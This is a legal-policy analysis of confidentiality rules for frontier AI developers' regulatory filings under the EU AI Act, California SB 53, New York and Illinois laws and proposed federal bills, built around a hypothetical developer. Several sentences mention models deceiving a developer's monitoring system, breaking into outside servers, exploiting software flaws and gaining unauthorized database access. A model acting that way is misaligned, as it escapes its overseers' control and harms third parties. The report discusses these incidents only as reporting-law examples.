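The first paragraph of Article 78, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, binds the Commission, the national authorities that police products, the private bodies that certify them, and anyone else "involved in the application of this Regulation". It covers whatever they obtain while carrying out their tasks, so a developer does not need to request confidentiality, and both volunteered information and answers to formal demands are covered. Section 705(d) of the DPA is narrower on both points.

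The paragraph then lists interests that officials must protect "in particular". The first is intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. The others are the effective enforcement of the Act, public and national security, criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information. The security interest helps Larkfield because it covers facts that are dangerous to publish but not obviously commercial, such as a cluster's address or a gap in its defenses.

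The article's protection of trade secrets has an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, a 2016 law that lets companies sue people who wrongly acquire, use or disclose their secrets. Article 5 requires courts to dismiss such a claim if the disclosure was an exercise of freedom of expression and information, revealed misconduct to protect the general public interest, was made by workers to representatives who needed the information, or protected another legally recognized legitimate interest.

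Suppose Larkfield assured the AI Office that its backup site was secure when its own engineers had reported otherwise. An official who revealed this could invoke the misconduct exception, but it is uncertain how much that would help. The exception applies to business secrets but not to the security interest, so an official who also published the technical weakness could still breach Article 78. Officials also owe a separate duty of professional secrecy under Article 339 of the EU's founding treaty, which contains no such exception. Article 5 was written to defend people against private lawsuits, so it is a poor basis for the Commission itself to publish a developer's file.

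The second paragraph allows authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risk and exercise their powers. They must have adequate cybersecurity and must delete the data as soon as they no longer need it. A legal duty to secure data doesn't prevent every breach, as the 2020 theft of vaccine documents from the European Medicines Agency showed, but deletion limits what hackers can steal.

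The article's third paragraph mostly concerns AI used by police, border and asylum authorities. When such an authority develops its own high-risk system, the technical documentation stays on the authority's premises and only inspectors with security clearance may see it. Commercial developers have no equivalent right, although a description of how Larkfield protects its model weights may be just as sensitive.

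The fourth paragraph leaves authorities free to exchange information and issue warnings. If the attack that still works on Larkfield's model also worked on its competitors' models, the AI Office could alert national authorities without asking Larkfield.

The fifth paragraph allows confidential information to be shared with foreign governments that have an agreement with the EU or a member state guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. It does not require officials to tell the developer. A copy sent to an American agency would become a record under FOIA, so a requester could ask for a document that Larkfield had filed only in Brussels. The agency could still invoke Exemption 4, which also covers information from foreign agencies.

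Article 53(7) applies Article 78 to everything obtained from model developers under Article 53, "including trade secrets", and Article 55(3) does the same for systemic-risk information. Neither clause mentions notices under Article 52, or answers and access under Articles 91 and 92, but the first paragraph of Article 78 is broad enough to cover them. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets. Readers could probably infer from Larkfield's place on that list that it had passed 10^25 operations, but not that it had exceeded that threshold by a factor of thirty.

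Article 78 does not define confidential business information or set a penalty for revealing it. Unlike the DPA, it relies on staff rules and national criminal law to punish officials who leak it.

### When the duty began

Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the amended text of Article 113 reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 78 carries a banner with a different date, 2 August 2026, which is when most of the Act began to apply.

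The earlier date makes sense because developers' duties under Articles 52, 53 and 55 began the same day. Article 113 does not bring forward the chapter containing the powers in Articles 91 and 92, and it expressly delays the fines for model developers. So for a year the AI Office had to keep developers' secrets but could not compel anyone to disclose them. Developers of models placed on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

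### Public requests for a model's file

Article 78 requires confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's public-access law. If someone asked the AI Office for Larkfield's file, the Commission would have to apply that regulation's own exceptions, using Article 78 as evidence of what the legislature wanted to protect. EU law has no direct counterpart to Exemption 3, under which a secrecy statute alone can justify withholding a record.

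Any EU citizen, resident, or company with a registered office in the EU can make a request. An American competitor could therefore apply through its Irish subsidiary. When a requested document came from a company, the Commission must consult that company unless it is already clear whether the document should be released. Larkfield could object to the release but not veto it. It could also sue, as companies have done over other EU disclosures.

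The exception for commercial interests does not apply if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, which the requester must demonstrate with specific reasons, not a general appeal to transparency. The exception for public security has no such override, so the Commission must refuse to release a document if doing so would undermine public security. These exceptions depend on the harm that release would do, so they can protect a test score that the AI Office's own staff produced. This avoids the difficulty American courts had with government tests of hearing aids.

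*PTC Therapeutics International v European Medicines Agency*, decided by the EU's Court of Justice in January 2020, shows what a company must prove to keep a document confidential. PTC made a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Another company asked the agency for a report on a clinical trial of the drug, and the agency decided to release it with a few passages blacked out. PTC wanted the whole report withheld, arguing that the agency should have presumed all of it confidential and that competitors could use the data to get their own products approved.

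PTC lost in both EU courts, despite an opinion in its favor from the advocate general, a court adviser whose views do not bind the judges. The Court of Justice held that an institution may rely on a general presumption of confidentiality where one exists, but does not have to and may examine each document instead. A company that objects must then explain how releasing particular passages would specifically and actually harm its interests, and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable, not hypothetical. PTC had objected to the release of the whole report without identifying passages whose release would harm it.

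The drug company in *Seife v. FDA* had been more specific, and its records stayed secret. Larkfield should avoid PTC's mistake by sending the AI Office a passage-by-passage explanation with the file. If Larkfield waited for a request, its staff might have only days to prepare the explanation.

The Court of Justice allows the Commission to presume that files from state subsidy, merger and cartel investigations should not be disclosed. The Commission can therefore refuse a request for a whole file without examining each document. The rules for those investigations give access only to certain parties, who need the file to defend themselves, and this limit would be pointless if any citizen could get the same papers through a public request. A requester can still defeat the presumption by showing that it does not cover a particular document or that there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

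The Commission would have a good case for the same presumption if it investigated Larkfield with a view to fining it. Its 2026 procedural rules restrict access to the file much as its cartel rules do, and forbid recipients to use the documents outside the case and related proceedings. A requester could reply that the Commission wrote those rules and cannot use them to reduce a right that the EU's legislature granted. The Commission would have a weaker case for a routine Annex XI file, because a company that files documents with its regulator and is accused of nothing looks more like PTC than like a suspected cartel member.

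Even a simple request can take a long time. In December 2025 a researcher asked for documents about the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models. According to the correspondence on AsktheEU, the Commission extended the 15-working-day deadline once and then missed it. It had identified more than 1,400 documents, mostly comments on the drafts or replies to an earlier consultation, and in February it proposed cutting the request to 15. The researcher objected that the legislation set no such limit, and the Commission later sent several batches of attachments. The request didn't concern a company's model, but a journalist who wanted Larkfield's red-team results before the model's next release would probably have to wait longer than that.

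### How the AI Office handles submissions

The code of practice is voluntary, but it affects how much the AI Office asks for. Its Model Documentation Form covers the Annex XI details and marks which entries are for the AI Office, for national authorities or for companies building on the model, so a developer does not have to send the full set to each of them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025) encourages signatories to share risk information with researchers and other outsiders, with "proportionate protection of sensitive information".

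A company that does not sign the code must prove its compliance some other way. A second European Commission *General FAQ*, on signing the code, warns that such a company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. A company that signs may therefore have to give regulators fewer of its secrets.

Rules for the more intrusive powers came later. In March, *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on draft procedures covering source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. The technology industry objected to much of the draft. The Commission adopted the final regulation in July, and it entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

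CCIA Europe, a trade association, complained in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that the draft regulation left out Article 78's cybersecurity duty and did not let developers formally object to outside experts. The final regulation improves on both points, though by less than CCIA Europe wanted. Experts must accept the confidentiality, security and deletion duties in Article 78, and the Commission must assess their security procedures before appointing them. It can dismiss an expert who fails to protect secrets. Developers may submit "reasoned observations" about an expert's independence or competence, but cannot block the appointment. The rules also do not stop one expert from testing several competitors' models, which CCIA Europe considers a risk even if nobody intends a leak.

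The most contentious rule lets the Commission make a developer switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access. This is reasonable, because a developer that could read the evaluators' questions might train the model to pass the test. But companies also use logs to detect theft. If Larkfield gave an outside expert access to its weights and turned off the logs, it could not tell whether the expert had copied the weights. CCIA Europe argued that the rule conflicts with the developer's own duty to secure the model, and proposed controlled testing environments that keep the logs running. The final text permits the order only "to the extent necessary" to protect the evaluation. The simplest compromise would be for a third party to hold the logs and open them only if someone suspected a theft.

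Developers send documents to the Commission digitally with a qualified electronic signature, which proves who sent a file and that nobody has altered it. The signature doesn't hide the file's contents, so for that developers depend on technical specifications that the Commission may issue separately. When a model supplies information in real time, the Commission chooses the method and may invite the developer to suggest another.

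A company's secrets can also reach its competitors' lawyers. Suppose the Commission decided to fine a rival and used Larkfield's test results to show that better safeguards were possible. Because the rival has a right to defend itself, a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts could read the full documents, sometimes only on the Commission's premises. The rival's own staff would see only versions with the secrets blacked out. The outside advisers must not pass on what they read. If they go to work for the rival or another company in the market within three years of the investigation, they must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these advisers.

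Larkfield might have little time to object to wider disclosure. If the Commission decides that information is not secret, or that an overriding interest justifies releasing it, the company has one week to respond. If the company objects, the Commission can still issue a reasoned decision and release the material, but it must wait at least a week after notifying the company. These two weeks are more time than section 705(d) guarantees. CCIA Europe asked for extensions in complicated cases, and a general clause in the final rules lets the Commission grant them.

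A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, and its members may also see company information. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits how many do. A request for information needs the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office must weigh it against the developer's trade secrets. If the AI Office agrees, only the member leading the task and the assigned contributors get access, through a secure system and after declaring how they will use the information. The AI Office can refuse if it foresees a security risk.

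### The dispute over source code

The power to demand source code was contested during the drafting of the AI Act. Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, obtained internal Commission documents about the drafting through a freedom-of-information request, under the same law that may one day expose a developer's file. According to *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes*, the documents contained several requests from the Commission's trade department to the department writing the Act. As a result, public authorities and outside auditors got a narrower right to see source code, on the ground that a digital trade agreement required it.

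Such agreements often forbid governments to require "the transfer of, or access to" the source code of software, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024). The clauses protect exporters from countries that demand their code as a condition of market entry and pass it to local competitors, but they can also stop a regulator from examining a product. The brief warns against fixing these rules in treaties before anyone knows what an effective audit of a complex AI system requires. Irion made a similar argument to members of the European Parliament and the Commission in January 2021. The University of Amsterdam's *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021) summarizes Irion's conclusion that the EU's negotiating position would limit the EU's own ability to regulate AI for consumers.

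The final Act gives regulators access to source code but limits when they can request it. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, national authorities can see the source code only if they need it to check compliance and have exhausted other methods or found them insufficient. For general-purpose models, Article 92 allows the AI Office to request access through source code without trying every other method first, although Article 78 still limits requests to what is strictly necessary. CCIA Europe wanted the procedural rules to make access to a model a last resort, with API queries as the preferred method.

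The EU continues to agree to these clauses. Its trade deal with India, published in February 2026, broadly prohibits requirements to hand over source code, according to Tech Policy Press' *How India's New Free Trade Agreement With the EU Limits AI Governance*. The exceptions are narrow and mostly allow regulators to react to a problem, so the clause may prevent routine audits. An Indian developer could cite it if the AI Office asked for its code, and the outcome would depend on how broadly a tribunal interpreted the exceptions.

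The weights of a modern AI model often matter more than its source code. The code that runs a large model may be short and fairly conventional, while the weights contain nearly everything the model learned. A treaty clause that mentions only source code may therefore leave the AI Office free to demand the weights.

### Larkfield's report in Brussels

Suppose Larkfield sells its model in the EU, and a competitor's Irish subsidiary asks the AI Office for a copy of Larkfield's full report. The filtering rules and data proportions are the entries safest from disclosure, as in the United States, because Larkfield can explain exactly how a rival would use them, which PTC failed to do.

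The cluster's address is much better protected than it would be under Exemption 4. Annex XI does not require Larkfield to disclose it, so the AI Office would have it only if it had asked or Larkfield had volunteered it. If the address is still secret and releasing it would help a saboteur, the public-security exception requires the AI Office to withhold it, and no public interest can override that exception. The same exception should protect the fact that the backup site has no traffic limit and the description of the attack that still works.

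Training compute should qualify as commercially sensitive, but the energy figure in the same file could reveal it. The EU AI Act lets a developer estimate a model's energy consumption from its computing resources, so a competitor that knows which chips Larkfield uses could work backward from the energy figure to the compute. Energy is also an environmental matter, and a 2006 regulation on environmental information presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing anything that relates to emissions into the environment. Electricity use is not itself an emission, so the Commission could probably show that the presumption does not apply. It would have more trouble if Larkfield had burned its own gas to power the cluster and reported the fuel.

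The score of 1 in 40 is the entry most likely to be disclosed. Larkfield would have to show that disclosing the number without the method would foreseeably damage its business. The requester could answer that people who rely on the model have a strong interest in knowing how often its safeguards fail. EU judges can weigh that interest against Larkfield's losses.

Confidentiality is less predictable with national authorities. Regulation 1049/2001 covers documents held by the EU institutions, while a copy held by a Swedish or Italian authority falls under that country's access law. Article 78 binds all the authorities but leaves much of the detail to 27 sets of national rules. According to the European Commission, national authorities can ask the AI Office to request documentation for them when they need it for supervision. A developer would benefit if the AI Office let those authorities read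 the file on its own system instead of sending them copies.

### Does Article 78 weaken oversight?

Gauci argues that Article 78 favors companies. Regulators may ask only for what is strictly necessary, a standard the Act does not define, while a company can claim trade secrecy with little evidence. Gauci fears that authorities will have to litigate before they see anything and that companies will meanwhile submit redacted documents. Gauci proposes requiring a company to justify its claim within 30 days or give the regulator access in a secure setting.

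Part of this criticism misreads Article 78. Gauci quotes it as providing that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but the published article does not contain those words. More importantly, Article 78 governs what officials do with information once they have it. It gives Larkfield no general right to withhold secret documents from the AI Office, and under Article 53(7) the file is expected to include trade secrets. Larkfield could challenge a demand as broader than necessary, but suing in the EU courts would not automatically suspend it, and the fines for refusing are large.

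Gauci draws on a 2025 ruling of the Court of Justice, *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, as do Margoni and King. A credit-scoring company had cited trade secrets in refusing to explain an automated assessment to the person it had assessed. The court held that a regulator or court, not the company, must examine the information and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation in each case. The ruling concerned data protection law, but Margoni and King would apply the same method to the AI Act, so that the developer would have to justify secrecy, an authority would decide, and a court could review the reasons.

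The 2026 procedural rules adopt much of this method. The European Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify each redaction and provide a public version, and can treat the material as not confidential if the company fails to do so. These rules apply only once the Commission has opened proceedings that could end in a fine. Routine documentation, which makes up most of what developers submit, has no comparable procedure, so Gauci's complaint still partly applies to it.

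The case for confidential access is that regulators would learn far less without it. *Recital 167* of the Act justifies the confidentiality duty as a way to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. No developer would willingly put its weights or unfixed security flaws in a public register, and a law that required it would help thieves more than the public. The AI Office can examine both because it has to keep them confidential.

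The public then has to trust the AI Office to act on what it learns. The scientific panel provides a partial check. A majority of its members can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, and the panel must publish its opinions and recommendations with business secrets removed. A member who thought the AI Office was ignoring Larkfield's backup site could try to persuade colleagues to support an alert, but could be dismissed for giving the details to a newspaper.

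## State AI laws and the bills before Congress

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful AI models, and each law has confidentiality rules for the reports it requires. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and, in March 2026, an amended version that closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 and added a requirement for a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

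In each state, developers publish some information, redacted where necessary, and send other information to officials, who may withhold it from the public. Congress has passed no similar law.

### What SB 53 makes public

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to those companies with yearly revenue above $500 million.

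Larkfield must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The framework covers ten subjects, including the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. With each new model, Larkfield must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

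SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose their total training compute, number of chips, cluster locations or data sources. A separate California law covers data sources. Readers can infer from Larkfield's framework that the company has probably passed 10^26 operations, but not by how much.

SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document where this is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The list omits confidential commercial information, embarrassment and the fear of a lawsuit, so as written it is narrower than Exemption 4. But SB 53 doesn't define a trade secret. According to an article in Lawfare, a law and security publication, virtually any information can qualify if it meets the general legal tests, one of which is that the company keeps it secret.

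For each redaction, the developer must describe "the character and justification" of what it removed, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. Larkfield could black out the statement that its backup site lacks a traffic limit and write that it had withheld details of network controls for cybersecurity reasons. It could do the same with the attack that still works.

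The score of 1 in 40 would be harder to redact, because it doesn't tell an attacker what to do. Larkfield might instead summarize the result in words, but SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so Larkfield could not write that its safeguards had stopped every attack.

### Who can check a redaction

Under California's SB 53, Larkfield does not have to give the state an unredacted copy of its framework, so state officials see the same redacted version as the public. By contrast, BIS sought full answers from developers in 2024, and the EU's AI Office can demand them, while the public sees much less.

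California's Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish "a compliant document", for up to $1 million per violation. An overly redacted framework arguably does not comply, and the Attorney General could seek the original during the lawsuit. But it is hard for the Attorney General to know when to sue. SB 53 helps by protecting employees who work on safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. One of them could reveal that a redaction hides a bad test result rather than a trade secret.

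The Lawfare article argues that states should give officials an explicit procedure to verify or contest redactions, as is good practice in other industries. Developers could reasonably object that sending unredacted documents to the state creates more copies that could be stolen. Officials could meet this objection by reading the redacted passages at the company's office. Without such a procedure, a company that redacts too much runs little risk unless an employee speaks up.

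### Reports that go only to the state

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries may be more revealing than the published ones because they can cover models that the company has not released or announced.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the date, a short plain description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

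Both kinds of report, along with reports from protected employees, are exempt from the California Public Records Act. Because the exemption covers the whole report, officials do not have to justify withholding each passage, which Exemption 4 would require. California's constitution requires the legislature to justify such limits on public access. The legislature said the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, and did not mention business secrets.

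The exemption covers an incident report only if it is submitted to the Office of Emergency Services, so if Larkfield first warned a city police department, the department would need another ground to withhold its copy. Like FOIA's exemptions, it also leaves officials free to publish exempt records. SB 53 has a stricter rule for the internal-use summaries, which requires the office to take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to staff with a specific need to know and to prevent unauthorized access. It has no equivalent rule for incident reports, and it sets no penalty for an official who leaks a summary or an incident report.

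SB 53 also lets the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. They must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but they do not have to notify the developer. The provision does not mention the internal-use summaries, which suggests that those should not be passed on.

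A report loses its blanket protection when California forwards it to a federal agency. Suppose Larkfield tells California that its model deceived the company's monitoring system, and California sends the report to the Commerce Department. If someone then requested the report from the department under FOIA, California's confidentiality law would not protect it, because FOIA's Exemption 3 recognizes only federal statutes. The department would have to use Exemption 4 and defend each redaction, perhaps with sworn evidence from a company that didn't know the department had the report.

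Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may also designate a federal reporting standard as equivalent to its own. A developer could then comply by meeting that standard, and might report only to the federal government. This would reduce paperwork, but the developer might trade a complete exemption from state public records law for a partial exemption from the federal one.

A federal contract can also limit what California learns. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body. If Larkfield's testing agreement with CAISI barred the company from revealing the results, Larkfield could argue that it must leave them out of its published summary.

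### Annual reports and the first year

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year to the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed. It must anonymize and combine the information, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Attorney General must produce a similar report on disclosures by employees, and must also protect the employees' identities.

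Removing names may not conceal a company's identity in such a small industry. If the state reported one case of a model deceiving its developer, and only one company had described such a case at a conference, readers could infer which company it was. SB 53 lets officials judge when a total is safe to publish.

SB 53's first year offers little evidence on how its secrecy rules work. The first official incident figures are not due until 2027, and the law does not require anyone to count redactions or assess whether they were necessary. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how California should implement the law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note that models have meanwhile exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. They conclude that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

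The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. If thieves copied Larkfield's weights from the backup site and nobody was hurt, Larkfield would probably not have to tell the Office of Emergency Services. OpenAI might not have had to report its models' break-in to Hugging Face's servers in July either, unless the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A low count in 2027 could therefore mean either that there were few problems or that few of them met the definition.

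### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's requirements take effect on 1 January 2027. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (Public.Law), developers may redact their published documents on the same grounds as in California, and must explain redactions and keep the originals in the same way. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. A New York framework may therefore contain more to redact.

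The larger differences concern what officials do with confidential reports. The table draws on the California and Illinois statutes and on the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Staff who may see internal-use reports | Those with a specific need to know | Those with authorization | Those with a specific need to know |
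| Reports that officials may pass on | Incidents and employee reports | Incidents and internal-use summaries | Incidents |
| Risks to secrets before sharing | Officials must strongly consider them | Officials may consider them | Officials must strongly consider them |
| Copies held by other agencies | No specific rule | Exempt from New York's records law | No specific rule |
| First annual report | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

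New York gives its officials the most freedom to share. They can send even an internal-use summary to any other governmental entity and may choose whether to consider the risk to trade secrets. But a report that the office shares with another governmental entity stays exempt from the state's records law. The state cannot extend that exemption to a federal agency, which must follow FOIA.

Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) also authorizes New York's regulator to consider new reporting or publication requirements, including a duty to send it the frameworks. The regulator could use this power to demand unredacted copies, which would give New York the check that California lacks. But the existing exemption covers incident reports and internal-use assessments, not full frameworks, so officials would need to find separate protection for the frameworks before asking for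 them.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a privately held developer to name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed, but the law has no provision on the confidentiality of owners' names. Without a specific exemption, a developer that wanted to keep an investor's name confidential would have to rely on New York's general records law, which protects trade secrets and other business information whose release would cause substantial competitive injury. This injury standard resembles the federal test that the Supreme Court rejected in *Argus Leader*.

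The New York and Illinois exemptions both contain cross-reference errors. New York exempts internal-use assessments "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to report them is in section 1422. Illinois exempts employee reports made under section 30 of its act, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20, and section 30 has nothing to do with reports. A requester could argue that neither exemption covers the documents it was meant for. Each state would have a good answer. New York developers assess internal risks under the framework that section 1421 requires, and the Illinois clause would be meaningless if read literally. Still, a legislature that wants certainty should fix the error.

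### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes closest to solving unchecked redactions. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the act's publication rules, including the limits on redaction. The auditor can see the unredacted documents, so it can judge whether Larkfield's redactions hide what Larkfield says they hide.

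The developer controls how the auditor sees them. Larkfield may require the auditor to work on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement and take no notes or copies. It may do this to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. These precautions greatly reduce the chance of a leak, but a ban on notes could make it hard for an auditor to compare a 200-page framework with the version on the company's website.

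The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, Larkfield must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If those officials ask to see the report, Larkfield must show them a redacted version. The act nevertheless exempts any unredacted audit reports and auditor's working papers that officials hold from the state's records law. Its drafters evidently expected the state to obtain some originals, perhaps through a lawsuit, but gave officials no direct right to demand them.

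Larkfield redacts the document in which the auditor criticizes Larkfield's redactions, but only on the permitted grounds. Larkfield and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and Larkfield cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the findings. But Larkfield chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. If it breaks the rules, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations.

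Private audits may spread before the Illinois requirement begins. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor's files are generally not government records, so FOIA would not cover them unless an agency obtained copies. Their confidentiality would depend mainly on the auditor's contract with the developer.

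### Three federal proposals

No federal proposal for regulating frontier AI had become law by early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues identify three serious proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a House Republican. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so a developer might have to file similar reports with the federal government and three states. If one of those governments released information from the reports, the other three could no longer keep it secret.

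The original FRONTIER Act promises to protect secrets but settles little. Trahan, Representative Jay Obernolte and four colleagues introduced it in July, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. Under the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), government-licensed private organizations would assess the largest developers, those that over three years took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

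The bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write rules for these assessments. The rules would have to include a secure way to submit reports and a process for "protecting trade secrets". This clause would not satisfy Exemption 3 by itself, because it requires an official to design a process but doesn't specify which records the government must withhold. It also lacks the citation that the 2009 rule requires.

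The July text goes further than SB 53 on redactions. It would let the Under Secretary set procedures for redacting and standards for the reasons companies must give. A rule could, for example, require Larkfield to explain what kind of trade secret each redaction covers, instead of just writing "trade secret" beside every one. But the rules are optional, since the text uses the word "may", so a reluctant Under Secretary could leave the details to companies.

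The bill would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive certain reports and referrals through a secure channel. The channel would protect a report in transit, but not from a public-records request after the state received it. In a state with no law on AI reports, the attorney general would have to apply the state's general rules on business secrets. Congress could avoid this by giving access only to states that promise to keep the reports confidential.

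The July text also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does, counting any theft of model weights or loss of control even if nobody is hurt. Incident reports based on that definition would give the government much more information, and would be more dangerous if they leaked. An account of how thieves entered Larkfield's backup site could help other thieves until the company fixed the problem.

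Hashim and colleagues compare the powers in the bills but not the secrecy rules. Those powers determine what a secrecy clause would need to cover. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and private verifiers would do the testing. Larkfield would have to put its best evidence in the application, as drug companies do, and competitors would have good reason to request it. If the regulator refused approval and Larkfield sued, the application would also become evidence in court, and a judge would decide what to seal.

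The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. The evaluators' test results could fall outside Exemption 4, as in the hearing-aid case, so Congress would have to name such results in the statute to protect them reliably.

The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's capabilities grow, or limit the "inputs" to its models. To enforce such a limit, officials would presumably need to know Larkfield's training compute and future plans, which the state laws do not require it to disclose. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. An injured person's lawyer would want the evaluators' files, and a FOIA exemption does not by itself block a demand for evidence in a lawsuit. Congress would have to decide whether plaintiffs could use those files. Allowing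 it might make companies less candid with evaluators, but prohibiting it might leave an injured person unable to prove that the company knew of the danger.

### What a law written for AI reports can settle

The main advantage of a specific law is that legislators can name the records they want to protect. A federal statute could list training notifications, descriptions of how developers secure model weights, and government test results, and cite FOIA's Exemption 3. Such a statute would avoid the breadth that weakens the DPA's secrecy clause.

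Such a law can also specify who may receive a report, which the DPA leaves unclear. SB 53 names the recipients, and New York extends its exemption to the copies that recipients hold. Neither approach specifies what a recipient may use the report for. Congress could copy the 2015 information-sharing act's limit on regulatory use. That limit would suit voluntary warnings about software flaws, but in a licensing law it would defeat the purpose of collecting the reports.

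Published totals and averages also need a rule. California requires officials to anonymize and combine incident reports but doesn't set a minimum number of companies for each combined figure. A statute could forbid publishing any figure based on fewer than, say, five developers. Because there are so few frontier developers, the government might then publish some figures only every few years.

Legislators can also decide in advance what information the public will get. SB 53 requires every large developer to publish a risk framework and summaries of its test results, so a journalist doesn't have to win a FOIA case to see them. But the exemption for confidential reports has no exception for harmless or important passages, so California can withhold an entire incident report, even years after the developer has fixed the fault and retired the model.

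A time limit on confidentiality would reduce that drawback. A law could keep Larkfield's planned training date secret until the company released the model, and its incident reports secret for a few years after it fixed the problem. The law could protect the filtering rules for as long as they remained a trade secret. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted originals for five years, but it gives the public no right to see them afterward.

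## What a company can do to stop or punish disclosure

FOIA's exemptions permit an agency to withhold records but do not require it to, so Larkfield could not sue under FOIA to stop BIS from releasing its report. It would need another law that forbids the release. The U.S. Supreme Court established this in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the leading case on lawsuits by submitters.

### Chrysler and the Trade Secrets Act

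As a government contractor, Chrysler had to report on the makeup of its workforce and its affirmative action programs. In May 1975 the Defense Logistics Agency told the company that outsiders had requested two documents about its assembly plant in Newark, Delaware. Chrysler objected nine days later. The agency replied the following week that it would release both documents in five days. Chrysler sued on the day the agency planned to release them, and a judge temporarily blocked the release.

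The Supreme Court unanimously rejected Chrysler's argument that FOIA's exemptions require an agency to withhold whatever they cover. FOIA lets judges order an agency to produce records it has wrongly withheld, but gives them no power to bar disclosure.

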